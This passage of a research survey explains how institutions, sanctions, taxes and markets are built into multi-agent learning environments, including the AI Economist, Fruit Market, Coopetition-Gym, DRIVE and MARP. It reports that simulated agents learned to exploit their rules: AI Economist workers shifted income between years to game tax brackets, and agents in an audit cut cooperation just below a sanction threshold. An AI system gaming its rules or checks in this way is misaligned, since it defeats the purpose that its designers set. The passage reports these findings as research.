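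| Monitoring | A chance of detecting each offence | Who watches, and who pays for it |
| Graduated sanctions | A fine that rises with past offences | Whether agents can see their own record |
| Quick, cheap conflict resolution | An appeal against a fine | What evidence the judge sees |
| Freedom to organise | No outside authority that overrules the group | Why an authority would want to interfere |
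| Nested groups | Small groups inside larger ones | Which level decides what |

Boundaries, monitoring and graduated sanctions are the easiest to program. Boundaries need only a list of who may use the resource, monitoring a probability of being caught, and sanctions a formula for the penalty. Conflict resolution is easy to program badly, because the simulator records who took every apple and a judge with access to those records is always right. Human disputes arise because nobody is sure what happened or because people read the same rule differently. To have real disputes, the designer must hide information from the judge. The last two principles need a second authority or several layers of groups, and most environments are too small to include them.

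Graduated sanctions are harder to reproduce in a simulation than they seem. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), a review, models the sanction at time t as Sₜ = f(number of earlier offences), where f never decreases. In the communities that Ostrom studied, the first sanction was often too small to make cheating unprofitable. She concluded that a small first penalty works mainly as information: the offender learns that others noticed the offence and still trust the offender. Losing half a point doesn't teach a reinforcement learner either of these things. Unless its observations include its record, it also can't tell a first offence from a fifth, so it can't learn that repeated offences bring larger penalties.

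The evidence for the principles is fairly good. Ostrom's chapter in Ingram and Hong reports that Michael Cox coded 33 papers that had tested them, of which 24 were moderately or highly supportive, four were neutral and five were negative. The chapter also cites an analysis of 130 forests in a dozen countries. Local people with a recognised right to harvest were more likely to monitor one another, and forests were in better condition where they did. These are comparisons of existing communities, so they don't prove that adding monitors would rescue a failing one. If boundaries on who may harvest encourage monitoring, as the forest analysis suggests, an experiment that removes one principle at a time may misjudge how much each contributes. Ostrom warned against treating the principles as blueprints, and they don't specify details a programmer needs, such as the size of a fine or the number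 of monitors.

### Switching the principles on

In *Axiomatisation of Socio-Economic Principles for Self-Organising Institutions*, Pitt, Schaumeier and Artikis wrote the first six principles as executable rules and switched them on in stages. In their simulation, 100 members and 20 outsiders draw on a pool that holds up to 10,000 units and refills at a changing rate.

In the easiest setting, all members obeyed the rules and half the outsiders stole. The pools ran dry after about 140 steps when the institution only policed the boundary. When it also allocated shares, a fifth of the pools lasted more than twice as long. All the pools survived to the end once the members could vote on the allocation method, because the members reacted to shortages faster than an outside official who reviewed the method every 50 steps.

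Next, half the members took up to 20% more than their share, and some others made honest mistakes. With only the first three principles in place, four-fifths of the pools ran dry by step 140. Adding monitors and expelling members at the first reported offence saved most of the pools, but drove out far more members than the 50 cheats because the monitors also reported honest mistakes. Under graduated sanctions, members were suspended for five steps for a first offence, ten for a second and fifteen for a third before expulsion. No pool ran dry and many more members stayed. Allowing appeals kept still more members, but a few pools ran dry because some cheats appealed successfully.

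In this simulation, each check on a member takes 50 units from the pool. Checking a tenth of the members uses 500 units a step, and checking a hundredth uses 50. When all members were honest, the frequent checks alone emptied every pool before step 150. When half of them cheated, the frequent checks saved 70% of the pools and the rare checks saved none. A designer who lets monitoring use no resources will therefore miss the possibility that an institution uses up the resource it protects.

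Pitt and colleagues overstated their result when they concluded that the principles are necessary and sufficient for lasting institutions of this kind. They added the principles cumulatively, did not remove single ones from the full set, and left out two of the eight. Their agents also follow hand-written rules under which a punished member may become more compliant, so the experiment assumes that sanctions can reform offenders. That is one of the things an experiment with learning agents would need to test.

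### The five harvesters get rules

In the orchard from the first section, a harvester who overharvests gains a net 4, and each of the other four loses 2.

A tax of more than 4 on each act of overharvesting removes the incentive to do it. But if the collector shares the revenue equally among the five, the offender gets a fifth of its tax back, so the tax has to exceed 5. Both figures assume that the collector detects every offence at no cost.

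Suppose instead that harvesters have to catch one another's offences. Each watcher independently catches an offence with probability 0.3, and the fine is 10. According to the review, the general condition for deterrence is that the probability of detection times the fine must exceed the gain from cheating.

| Watchers | Chance of being caught | Expected fine | Culprit's gain after the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
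| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 5.1 | −1.1 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 6.6 | −2.6 |

Suppose a harvester is tempted to break a rule and can see how many of its four neighbours are watching. It takes at least two watchers to deter it, and watching reduces a neighbour's reward by 1. If nobody watches, a neighbour that starts watching loses 1 and deters nothing, so nobody starts. If exactly two watch, either would gain 1 by stopping but lose 2 when the offence resumed, so both continue. A third watcher would lose 1 for no benefit. Having no watchers and having exactly two are therefore both stable. If independent learners begin with no watchers, none has a reason to start watching alone, even though the better outcome is available under the same rules.

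The numbers change if all five harvesters are tempted to overharvest, because watchers don't fine themselves. With two watchers, each is watched only by the other, so it expects a fine of 3 and overharvests. A third watcher prevents this. It gives up 1 to watch but saves 4, because the other two no longer overharvest.

These results also depend on the harvester seeing the watchers before it acts. In a game by Weissing and Ostrom, which the review describes, an upstream farmer decides whether to steal water while a downstream farmer decides whether to monitor, and neither sees the other's choice. The downstream farmer earns a reward for catching a thief. No fixed pair of choices is stable. If the upstream farmer never steals, the downstream farmer has no reason to monitor, but once monitoring stops, the upstream farmer gains by stealing. In equilibrium, each farmer randomizes so that the other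 does equally well with either choice. Suppose stealing gains 4, monitoring costs 1 and catches a thief with probability 0.3, the fine is 20 and the monitor's reward is 5. Then the downstream farmer monitors 4/(0.3 × 20), or two-thirds, of the time, and the upstream farmer steals 1/(0.3 × 5), also two-thirds, of the time. Doubling the fine halves the monitoring and leaves the stealing unchanged, while doubling the monitor's reward halves the stealing. Learning agents may not settle at exactly these frequencies, but a designer who raises only the fine may not reduce stealing.

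So far the watchers have agreed on what counts as an offence. Suppose there are two ways to overharvest, picking too many apples and picking from young trees, and one watcher fines only the first while the other fines only the second. Both pay 1 to watch. A harvester that overharvests in either way can be fined by only one watcher, so it expects a fine of 3 and goes ahead. If both watchers fined both acts, the expected fine would be 5.1, enough to deter the harvester with no extra spending on watching. The purpose of a classification institution such as the altar is to give watchers this shared definition of an offence.

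### Taxes, payments, contracts and reputations

The next table lists options other than fines and taxes. Each would stop overharvesting in the orchard if the requirements in the last column are met.

| Incentive | How it works in the orchard | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Overharvesting costs an extra 5 or more | Certain detection and a collector |
| Quota | The trees release only a modest amount | Control over the trees |
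| Payment | Four neighbours pay a tempted harvester 1.25 each | Neighbours who don't leave the paying to others |
| Contract | All five agree to forfeit 5 for overharvesting | Someone to hold the deposits and judge breaches |
| Reputation | After one offence, nobody practises restraint again | Reliable memory and patient agents |
| Peer sanction | Watchers impose a fine of 10 | Enough agents willing to watch |

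In theory, four neighbours can pay a harvester not to offend, because an offence gains the harvester 4 and loses them 8 in total. But each neighbour would prefer the other three to pay. A contract avoids this problem if it takes effect only when all five harvesters sign, since any refusal then returns everyone to −4. In some environments, a social planner learns the tax rate.

Reputation deters overharvesting only when agents place enough value on future rewards. A harvester that overharvests gains 4 now and loses 4 at every later step, for a discounted total of 4 − 4γ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. This total is 0 when γ is 0.5, so agents with a higher discount factor prefer restraint. However, one false accusation would permanently end cooperation, so the review favours graduated sanctions wherever agents make mistakes or observe poorly.

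Another weakness of most of these incentives is that their size is fixed. If the price of apples rises tenfold, the temptation rises from 4 to 40, and two watchers with a fine of 10 deter nobody. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with DRIVE, a method in which the agents' own rewards set the size of the incentive.

Suppose one harvester overharvests and gets 4, while each neighbour gets −2, which is also its recent average. An agent reports its reward to its neighbours when a step went at least as well as it expected, so the overharvester reports 4. Each neighbour subtracts this from its own average and sends back the difference, −6. The overharvester adds the lowest difference it receives to its reward and ends up with −2. Each neighbour subtracts the difference from its own reward and ends up with 4. In a two-player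 Prisoner's Dilemma, this swaps the payoffs for exploiting and being exploited, so cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. This remains true if every reward is multiplied by ten.

Altmann and colleagues tested DRIVE in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two versions of a coin-collecting game and a twelve-agent Harvest, with 20 training runs each. With constant rewards, DRIVE had no clear advantage over MATE, an earlier method in which agents exchange tokens of a fixed size, and MATE did slightly better in Harvest. The researchers then made the rewards grow steadily, shrink, jump in steps or oscillate. DRIVE kept its level of cooperation, apart from brief dips when the oscillation brought rewards close to zero. MATE withstood the changes only when rewards grew steadily in Harvest, and in other cases it sometimes did worse than agents with no incentives.

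The guarantee covers changes that scale or shift every reward alike. If the price of apples rose but the price of pears did not, the game itself could change. DRIVE also depends on honest reports, and Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that false ones could undermine cooperation. In the orchard, a neighbour would be tempted to lie because exaggerating its losses raises its own adjusted reward. The adjustments also don't balance as payments would. The culprit gives up 6 while each of its four neighbours gains 6, so the adjusted rewards add up to 14 in a group that really lost 4. That is acceptable as a training signal, but a model of compensation among people would need a source for the extra 18.

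### Coopetition-Gym v1

Researchers often choose an institution because an earlier environment had it, but Pant and Yu (2026), in *Coopetition-Gym v1*, give explicit reasons for each of their twenty environments. "Coopetition" is a term from management research for cooperation between rivals, such as two electronics firms that share a factory but compete for customers. At each step, an agent chooses a level of cooperation between zero and a fixed maximum, and formulas turn all the agents' choices into payoffs. There are no maps to move around or apples to collect. This avoids a problem in Gathering and Wolfpack, where one choice was harder to carry out than another, but it also lets agents choose cooperation directly, which those games did not.

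Every environment comes from one of four earlier technical reports by Pant and Yu, on interdependence, trust, collective action and reciprocity. Several contain recognisable institutions. One is a market with public reputations, another penalises negotiators for breaking commitments, and a third expels coalition members that contribute too little. In the trust environments, trust falls three times as fast as it grows, a ratio Pant and Yu take from behavioural research.

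Four environments also have a historical justification. Pant and Yu set the parameters from records of real relationships, and two analysts used a checklist to score how well the simulated events matched the documented ones. The Samsung–Sony screen venture scored 59 out of 60, the Renault–Nissan alliance 49 out of 60, the Apache web server community 52 out of 60 and Apple's App Store 48 out of 55. A close match makes a mechanism plausible, but other mechanisms might have matched the same history. Pant and Yu advise reading the four cases as existence proofs, not as representative samples.

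The graduated-sanction commons, which is not among the four, is justified by Ostrom's fifth principle. Six agents share a resource for 200 steps, the longest run in the suite, so that sanctions have time to rise and fall. Punishment grows with the severity and frequency of past defection and eases when cooperation resumes. Agents choose only how much to cooperate and have no separate action for monitoring or fining others, so the environment suits research on how agents respond to escalating penalties, but not on who would bear the burden of imposing them.

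The printed formulas for reciprocity compare an agent's contribution with its own average over the last five steps. If an agent has contributed nothing for five steps, its average is zero, so contributing nothing again counts as no change. This part of the reward therefore reacts when behaviour gets worse but ignores steady free-riding, so the escalating punishment has to come from a separate rule.

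Explicit formulas at least let readers check an environment's incentives. In the collective-action environments, the group produces 25 × (total effort)^0.7, and each of four agents receives a quarter of it. Each agent can exert up to 50 units of effort, and each unit lowers its own payoff by 1. Pant and Yu state that self-interested agents would contribute about 3.5 each, but solving their equations gives about 34 each, or 137 in total. At that level the agents earn about 161 each, compared with 205 at full effort. The dilemma is therefore much milder than the published figure implies, which matters to anyone choosing the environment as a hard test.

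The suite's best methodological idea is to separate payoffs from rewards. Researchers can train each agent on its own payoff, on its own payoff plus a weighted share of the other agents' payoffs, or on the group's average payoff, without changing the environment's rules. In 11 of the 20 environments, the leading family of learning algorithms changed when the reward included other agents' payoffs. A ranking of algorithms may therefore depend on a reward setting that readers overlook.

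Pant and Yu's experiments vary only the rewards in this way. They do not remove the graduated sanction or replace it with a flat fine, so they do not show how much the graduation contributes. A separate audit tested how easily an agent could cheat. In 504 tests, one agent abruptly stopped cooperating at some point in the second half of an episode while the others cooperated at half the maximum, and it never gained at its partners' expense. When it reduced its cooperation gradually over the last fifth of the episode, it gained in six environments, by at most 0.41%. Pant and Yu attribute these gains to the threshold at which sanctions begin. Any designer who writes "punish if the drop exceeds x" should expect agents to look for drops just below x.

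### MARP: steering the group without an institution

A designer who controls all the agents may not need to add institutions, norms or incentives to the environment. *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?* (Caftory, Zemach and colleagues, 2026) leaves the environment unchanged and replaces the agents' rewards. Its method, MARP (multi-agent reward prediction), starts from a score for a whole episode, such as the total harvest, equality or peace. A program compares pairs of episodes and records which scored higher. A neural network then learns to assign a reward to each observation and action so that the rewards in the better episode add up to more. If the two sums are s₁ and s₂, the network's probability that the first episode is better is e^s₁ / (e^s₁ + e^s₂), so sums of 3 and 2 give 0.73. All agents share this network, and each trains on the rewards the network predicts.

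Caftory and colleagues tried MARP in Harvest. Agents rewarded for their own apples and trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, overharvested and never recovered, while agents trained with MARP did recover. In one version of MARP, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an isolated apple than for eating one with four neighbours. It learned this from comparisons of whole episodes, without any information about how apples regrow. The researchers could also change the goal without redesigning anything else. When they rewarded only efficiency, equality fell steadily in the other version of MARP. When they retrained with episodes scored by efficiency times equality, equality ended up high and efficiency did not suffer. Combining efficiency with peace or with sustainability also worked.

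This is a serious alternative to building institutions, and it needs no watchers or fines. As Caftory and colleagues acknowledge, the evidence comes from one environment, with similar agents and a fixed formula in place of human judges. The PPO baseline is also weak. An older algorithm eventually recovered in the same game when each agent was rewarded only for its own apples, as it had for Perolat and colleagues, so PPO's failure is partly due to the algorithm itself. Caftory and colleagues don't compare their approach with a tax, a contract or peer sanctions.

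MARP removes the conflict of interest, as does rewarding each harvester for the group's total, and it works only if one party chooses the score and controls every agent's training. The restraint it produces also doesn't protect the group from an outsider, the same weakness the prosocial agents in Melting Pot had. If a harvester rewarded only for its own apples joins four trained with MARP, no rule in the environment gives it a reason to stop overharvesting.

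## How are markets, trade and taxes built into learning environments?

Designers can program the exchange and let agents decide only what to buy, what to sell and at what price, or they can give agents goods and a way to hand them over, and see whether trade develops. Salesforce's AI Economist, a simulated economy, has a ready-made market because it was designed to study taxes. DeepMind designed Fruit Market to study how trade begins, so its agents have to discover trade themselves. Later simulators model national economies with households, firms and a government.

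### The AI Economist: gathering, trading and building

*The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2022) places four or ten workers on a grid with patches of wood and stone. Workers collect materials by walking onto them, and can turn one unit of wood and one of stone into a house. Each house earns its builder between 10 and 30 coins depending on building skill, which differs between workers and stays fixed. These coins come from outside the simulation and stand for the rest of the economy. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, divided into ten tax years.

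Workers can also trade. At any step, a worker can offer to buy or sell one unit of wood or stone for a price between 0 and 10 coins. The offer stays open for up to 50 steps, and the program matches it with the best opposite offer, wherever the other worker is on the map. Each trade uses the price of the older offer, so if a worker bids 8 coins for a stone while two sellers are already asking for 3 and 7, it gets the stone for 3.

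Every action costs labour. In the preprint of the study, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) list the costs as 0.21 for moving or gathering, 0.05 for trading and 2.1 for building. A worker's reward at each step is the change in its utility:

u = (C^(1−η) − 1) / (1 − η) − L

Here C is the worker's coins, L is its total labour so far, and η (eta), set at 0.23, determines how quickly the utility of extra coins falls. For a worker that already has 1,000 coins, one more coin adds about 0.2 to its utility. A house that pays 10 coins would add about 2.0, which is less than the 2.1 that the labour of building subtracts. A house that pays 22 coins would add about 4.5, so a skilled worker with the same savings should keep building.

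The workers learned to specialise, although no rule assigned them jobs. An earlier version of the study, *The AI Economist* (2020), describes a typical episode without taxes. The two least skilled workers, who would have earned 11.3 and 13.3 coins per house, only gathered materials and sold them. The most skilled worker, who earned 22.2 coins per house, spent almost the whole episode building. The remaining worker built several houses early, then switched to gathering and selling.

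### The planner and its objective

At the start of each tax year, a social planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets. The brackets follow the 2018 US federal income tax, with one coin standing for $1,000. Each rate can be anything from 0% to 100% in steps of five points, which allows 21⁷, or about 1.8 billion, schedules. At the end of the year, a worker with income z pays

T(z) = Σⱼ τⱼ × (the part of z that falls in bracket j)

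where τⱼ is the rate for bracket j. The program then divides the revenue equally among all the workers, so each gets back a share of its own tax, as the harvesters did under the orchard tax.

Taxes change which work is worthwhile for a worker. Suppose the skilled worker with 1,000 coins faces a 75% tax rate on the 22 coins from its next house. It keeps 5.5 coins and gets back a quarter of the 16.5 it pays in tax, for a total of about 9.6. Those coins are worth about 2.0 to it, which is less than the effort of building, so it stops. The planner can see incomes, savings and market prices, but not skills, so it cannot tell a worker with little skill from a skilled one that has decided to do less. Economists who study optimal taxation usually assume that governments face the same limit.

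The planner's reward is the change in a measure of social welfare. One version multiplies equality by productivity:

swf = [1 − N/(N − 1) × Gini] × (total coins)

Suppose four workers end up with 100, 100, 200 and 600 coins. The Gini coefficient is 0.4, equality is 0.47 and welfare is 467. If a tax discourages some building but leaves them with 150, 150, 200 and 400 coins, total production falls by 10%, equality rises to 0.70 and welfare rises to 633. This welfare measure ignores labour, so a rested workforce and an exhausted one get the same score if their coins are the same. Zheng and colleagues also used a "utilitarian" measure that includes labour, a weighted sum of the workers' utilities, Σ ωᵢuᵢ. Each weight ωᵢ is inversely proportional to worker i's coins, so the poorest count most.

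### Why the two-level problem is hard to train

The planner wants the tax rates that give the highest welfare once the workers have adapted to them:

maximise swf(τ, π*(τ)) over τ

where π*(τ) stands for the workers' best policies under the rates τ. The orchard shows the difficulty. Suppose a planner raises the tax on overharvesting from 3 to 6, which is enough to deter it, and checks the result immediately. The harvesters are still overharvesting because they learned to do so under the old tax, so the new one seems useless. It works only after they have relearned. Meanwhile, every change the planner makes alters what the harvesters should be learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the problem as non-stationary on both levels.

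Retraining the workers from scratch for each of 1.8 billion schedules would be impossible, so Zheng and colleagues trained workers and planner together. They stabilised the process with three curricula, which start with an easy version of the problem and make it harder:

- **Labour costs** start low and rise gradually, before there are any taxes. Untrained workers waste most of their effort, and at full cost they would learn to do nothing.
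- **Tax rates** have a ceiling of 10% when taxes begin, which rises to 100%. Otherwise a planner experimenting at random could take all of a worker's income before it had learned to earn any.
- **The planner's randomness** starts high and then falls. An added term in its training objective rewards it for varying its choices, so the workers experience many different schedules and learn to respond to whatever rates they see.

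The planner began to improve its taxes roughly 30 million steps into a billion-step phase of training. When the researchers reduced its randomness too quickly, it never improved, partly because the workers were still making poor decisions and their responses were misleading about each tax's effects. Even with all three curricula, welfare varied widely early in training.

### How much better than the Saez formula?

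The main comparison is with a formula published in 2001 by the economist Emmanuel Saez. It gives the best marginal rate at each income z in an economy where people choose once how much to work:

τ(z) = (1 − G(z)) / (1 − G(z) + a(z)e(z))

G(z) is the weight society places on extra money for people earning more than z. The term a(z) is larger where many people earn about z and few earn more. The elasticity e(z) is the percentage by which income rises when people keep 1% more of each coin they earn. The best tax rate is higher when people respond less to taxes. For example, if G is 0.4 and a is 2, the best rate is 26% at an elasticity of 0.87 and 9% at an elasticity of 3.

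Zheng and colleagues first tested their planner in a simple economy where the right answer is known because the formula's assumptions hold. In this economy, 100 workers each choose their hours once and never interact. The planner learned almost the same tax schedule that the formula gives and achieved the same welfare.

In the world of wood and stone, the learned taxes did better than the formula. With four workers, they scored more than 8% higher on the utilitarian measure and more than 12% higher on equality times productivity. With ten workers on a similar map, the gains were 2% and 8.6%. The learned taxes also beat a version of the US federal schedule and an economy without taxes in every comparison except one. On a map divided by water, their lead over the US schedule in equality times productivity was not statistically significant.

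The 2020 version reported a larger gain of 16% over Saez. There, the researchers estimated the elasticity from the workers' incomes and tax rates, as an economist would with real data. For the later versions, they tried many elasticities in the formula and kept the one that produced the highest welfare. This fairer comparison probably accounts for some of the drop, but other details of the simulation also changed.

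The standard estimate of the elasticity was about 0.87, but the formula worked best with a value of about 3. Zheng and colleagues attribute much of the gap to trade. When the tax on incomes between 204 and 510 coins rises, the best builder buys less wood and stone. Prices fall, and the gatherers earn less, although their own incomes never reach that bracket. The formula assumes that each person responds to taxes independently, so it misses this effect.

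The learned schedule for the four-worker economy looks odd, with its highest rates between 39 and 160 coins and its lowest in the brackets on either side. Zheng and colleagues say they cannot give an intuitive explanation for such schedules and acknowledge that this makes them harder to use in practice. A government would have to justify its tax rates to taxpayers.

### Workers that learned to avoid tax

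The most skilled workers also learned to pay less tax by alternating between years of high and low income, although the program had no instruction about tax avoidance. Suppose the rate is 60% on the first 100 coins of a year's income and 20% on anything above that. A worker that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 60 each time, or 120 in total. If it earns nothing in the first year and 200 in the second, it pays 60 + 20 = 80.

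This "tax gaming" differs from evasion because the workers cannot hide income. It works only if some higher bracket has a lower rate. If the two rates in the example were reversed, workers would pay 40 in tax on steady earnings and 80 on uneven earnings. Accordingly, the researchers saw no gaming under the US federal schedule, where rates rise with income, but did see it under the Saez and learned schedules. Gaming reduced the learned planner's revenue, but the planner still collected more than the alternatives.

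Tax gaming shows an advantage of learning agents over formulas that assume a fixed response to taxes. Economists call the general problem the Lucas critique: a relationship estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour. Zheng and colleagues state that their method avoids the critique because workers keep adapting, but this is true only for the kinds of adaptation the simulation allows. The workers cannot move to another country, work for cash or vote the planner out. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the same point about the welfare rankings, which also depend on how welfare is measured.

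### Would the taxes work on people?

The workers' responses also depend on numbers that the designers chose. If building took 1 unit of labour instead of 2.1, the skilled worker in the earlier example would keep building at a tax rate of 75%. Zheng and colleagues set workers' skills and the labour each action takes so that workers would have to plan and incomes would roughly match the 2018 US distribution. But many combinations of these settings could produce the same distribution of incomes and still imply different responses to a new tax. They argue that rational workers are an important benchmark, and that the assumption of rationality suits taxation because the stakes are high and the decision comes up repeatedly. They also say that their conclusions are not meant for real economies.

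The 2020 version also tested the taxes on people. The researchers recruited US participants through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Groups of four played five-minute games under four tax systems in random order, and each participant earned $5 plus a bonus based on their utility. For the AI system's tax, the researchers used one fixed schedule, nicknamed "Camelback", which they had chosen from several that performed well in simulation. People produced less than the simulated workers, so the researchers divided the income limits of all the brackets by three, but they made no other changes to the tax.

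| Measure | How Camelback did with human players |
|---|---|
| Equality times productivity | About as well as Saez, and significantly better than no taxes |
| Welfare weighted towards the poorest | Significantly better than Saez, the US schedule and no taxes |

The first result comes from 51 games and the second from 60, after the researchers excluded 14 games with very low production, some of which had connection problems.

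This is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the system's main advantage. The researchers switched off trading because none of the interfaces they tried was usable enough, yet they had attributed the Saez formula's poor performance in simulation to trade. The screen also showed players how many more houses they could profitably build, which pushed them towards the rational behaviour that the simulation assumes. Players still behaved differently from the simulated workers, blocking one another's access to wood and stone and sometimes trapping others in corners.

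The researchers did not recommend the schedule for real use. They took the same position in a follow-up on pandemic policy, *Building a Foundation for Data-Driven, Interpretable, and Robust Policy Design* (2021), which describes its simulation as a proof of concept.

### Fruit Market: agents that have to discover trade

The AI Economist gave its workers a lot of help with trading. The program matched buyers with sellers across the whole map, and coins already had value. All the workers also shared one neural network, so once two of them had traded by chance, the others could start looking for trades too. *Emergent Bartering Behaviour in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, by Johanson, Hughes, Timbers and Leibo, removes most of this help.

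In Fruit Market, ten players walk among apple and banana trees. Half are apple farmers, who harvest two apples as soon as they reach a ripe apple tree but have only a 5% chance per step of harvesting from a banana tree. They get a reward of 1 for eating an apple and 8 for eating a banana. Banana farmers have the opposite skills and tastes. Each player could get by without trading, but all would do much better by harvesting the fruit they are good at harvesting and swapping it for the other. There is no money. Each of the 16 agents in the population learns separately.

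To trade, an agent announces an offer, such as two apples for one banana, which others can see from up to four squares away. If a nearby agent's offer is compatible, the program swaps the fruit. When several offers are compatible, it gives priority to the most generous. Because the program makes the swap, agents can't cheat each other, but they still have to learn to carry fruit, find a partner and choose a price.

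The agents learned to trade quickly. When the two kinds of tree were equally common, they went from swapping one apple for one banana to swapping three for three. When apple trees were twice as common, they settled on two bananas for three apples. Every price the game allows, from three bananas per apple to three apples per banana, leaves both sides better off than eating the fruit they harvest easily, so the rewards did not force this particular price. Across a wide range of tree densities, the scarcer fruit usually had the higher price.

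The agents were less responsive to changes in demand. Johanson and colleagues multiplied the banana farmers' reward for apples by up to five and expected the farmers to compete by offering more bananas. Neither the price nor the number of apples harvested rose. The researchers call their supply-and-demand results a partial success.

Location also affected prices. On maps where apples and bananas grew in different regions, each fruit was cheaper where it was plentiful, and some agents became merchants who carried fruit from one region to the other. In one experiment with two banana farmers in the same middle region, the one that regularly bought and resold fruit earned 1,289 per episode, while the one that never resold any earned 927. Merchants couldn't have appeared in the AI Economist because a single market covers its whole map.

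### What trade needed

Johanson and colleagues then changed one part of the environment at a time. Several small changes prevented trade or made prices stop following scarcity.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| No penalty for hunger | Almost no trade |
| No hunger penalty, and farmers can harvest only their own fruit | Trade appeared, but later |
| Free movement | Trade continued, but harvests barely responded to prices |
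| Movement four times as costly | Very little trade |
| Dropping or giving fruit instead of making offers | Agents almost immediately stopped using these actions |
| Only exactly matching offers count | Little or no trade in 4 of 14 settings, and unpredictable prices |
| Agents can accept the best nearby offer directly | More trade, but only one group made offers |
| An older learning algorithm | No trade, and many agents never learned to feed themselves |

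Under the hunger penalty listed in the table, an agent that hasn't eaten for 30 steps loses 1 reward per step until it eats. Trained agents almost never incur this penalty, yet removing it reduced everyone's rewards. Without it, agents ate their fruit as soon as they picked it, because eating was the first rewarding thing they had learned, and an agent with no fruit can't discover what offers do. Apple farmers also spent much of their time slowly harvesting bananas for themselves, so they had few apples to sell. The penalty gave agents a reason to harvest the fruit they could pick easily and carry some spare, which led to their first trades.

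Dropping and giving failed for a similar reason. An agent that drops an apple can pick it up and eat it, and one that gives an apple away may get nothing in return. Both agents would have to resist the immediate reward at the same time before either could learn that trading is beneficial. People solve this problem with trust, reputation or contracts. Fruit Market solves it by making the swap automatic, so the designers built in the market's protection against theft.

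Johanson and colleagues also built some of the competition into the environment. Because the program gives priority to generous offers, an agent that offers slightly more than its rivals sells sooner and can learn that a better price attracts buyers. When they removed this rule and required exact matches, agents often stayed at one apple for one banana or moved to a price that made no economic sense. The link between scarcity and price therefore emerged from learning but depended on a trading rule that rewards competition.

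A designer can also fix prices almost completely. In another experiment, the researchers added a marketplace that always bought and sold at one ratio. When it stood in the middle of the map, the entire population adopted its price, even when that was three apples for one banana. As the researchers moved it further into barren ground, the agents traded more among themselves and the price returned towards one for one. The marketplace also made trade easier to learn. Agents traded even when the penalty for moving was four times as high, because they always knew where to find a partner.

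### From ten workers to national economies

Ten workers are too few to study unemployment, saving or the effect of interest rates. *Analyzing Micro-Founded General Equilibrium Models with Many Agents using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Curry, 2022) describes an economy with 100 worker-consumers, 10 firms and a planner that taxes and redistributes. The economy is a version of the real business cycle model, a standard macroeconomic model in which households decide how much to work and consume, and firms decide how much to produce. Economists usually simplify such models by treating all households as one average household, but in Curry's version the individual agents learn.

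Standard multi-agent learning found only trivial solutions to this model. Such an economy could get stuck if workers have learned to stay at home and wages are low. A firm that raises wages gains nothing until someone notices, and no worker gains by looking for a job while wages stay low. As in the AI Economist, a curriculum solved the problem.

*TaxAI* (2023) increased the scale to 10,000 agents. It uses the Bewley–Aiyagari model, in which households have unpredictable incomes and save for bad years. Households choose how much to work and save, and a government sets fiscal policy. The researchers set the model's parameters using real data and compared seven multi-agent learning algorithms with two methods from economics. The learning algorithms generally did better at achieving the model's goals, but this doesn't show that real households would respond to a new tax as the model's households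 do.

These models reach such numbers partly by leaving things out. Households in TaxAI don't move around a map or search for trading partners, so the model can't show how a market starts or why one fails to start. But unlike the AI Economist, it can represent saving over a lifetime and a realistic distribution of wealth.

*EconGym* (2025) is designed to cover a wider range of questions than earlier simulators, each of which was built for a narrow set. It lets researchers combine roles such as households, firms, banks and governments, and choose a separate decision method for each. A researcher could study a pension reform and a tax reform together, or compare a government that learns its policy with one that follows an economist's rule. In the more complex tasks, learning agents guided by methods from economics performed best. This is consistent with the AI Economist, where learning took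 a long time and needed careful preparation.

In *LLM Economist* (2025), language models act as both the workers and the tax planner. Up to 100 workers, with backgrounds based on US census statistics, decide how much to work, and the planner proposes tax rates and revises them after seeing the results. Its taxes also produced higher welfare than taxes set by the Saez formula. Designers no longer have to write one utility function for everybody, since the models can reason from a description of a person's circumstances. This is an improvement only if the models' choices resemble those of real people.

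### More than one stable outcome

Even if the workers' goals and circumstances are right, a simulated economy may have several stable outcomes, and training may reach only one of them. In a stable outcome, called a Nash equilibrium, no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. Curry's method looks for an approximate equilibrium, in which no type of agent, such as the firms, could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy. To check a result, the method trains one type further while holding the other types' policies fixed, and measures how much that type improves. Littman used a similar test when he trained challengers against frozen soccer policies. This kind of test can show that a result is unstable, but it can't prove stability, because the extra training might miss a better policy.

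In the version of the model that is open to outside trade, Curry's method found a range of clearly different approximate equilibria. The same rules can therefore lead to different economies, and a tax that works well in one could work badly in another.

By contrast, when Zheng and colleagues repeated the AI Economist's training with different random starting points, the planner learned similar taxes each time. The median distance between two tax schedules was 0.15 for the same map and objective, compared with 0.57 for different ones. Their procedure therefore gives consistent results. But every run used the same curricula and a single network for all the workers, and both could steer training towards the same equilibrium even if others exist.

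Fruit Market can produce arbitrary inequality. When agents could accept offers directly, one group of farmers made all the offers in each of 14 experiments, and the other group only accepted them. With equal numbers of both trees, the banana farmers made the offers and earned almost 1,500 per episode, while the apple farmers earned just over 1,000. Nothing in the rules favoured either side, but someone who saw only the final incomes could wrongly attribute the gap to skill or resources.

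*Deep mechanism design*, a review of learned economic policies, notes that social dilemmas often have both good and bad equilibria, and suggests that a planner could make the good ones more likely. In the orchard, for example, having no watchers or two was stable. If a planner paid one neighbour to watch, a second would gain by joining, and the planner could stop paying once both were watching.

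## How realistic does an environment need to be?

Small details can decide what agents learn. In Fruit Market, trade nearly disappeared when the researchers removed a hunger penalty that trained agents almost never incurred. Copying the real world as closely as possible has drawbacks, though, because every added detail makes training slower or the results harder to explain. Designers can also be realistic about one thing and not another. TaxAI, for example, has 10,000 agents but no map for them to move around. An environment can also contain players that behave much like real people but only choose a number.

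### Six parts of realism

| Part | Cheap version | Realistic version | Main cost of realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Two | Dozens or thousands | Learning is less stable, and it is harder to tell whose action caused what |
| Observation | The whole map | A small window | Agents need memory and more training |
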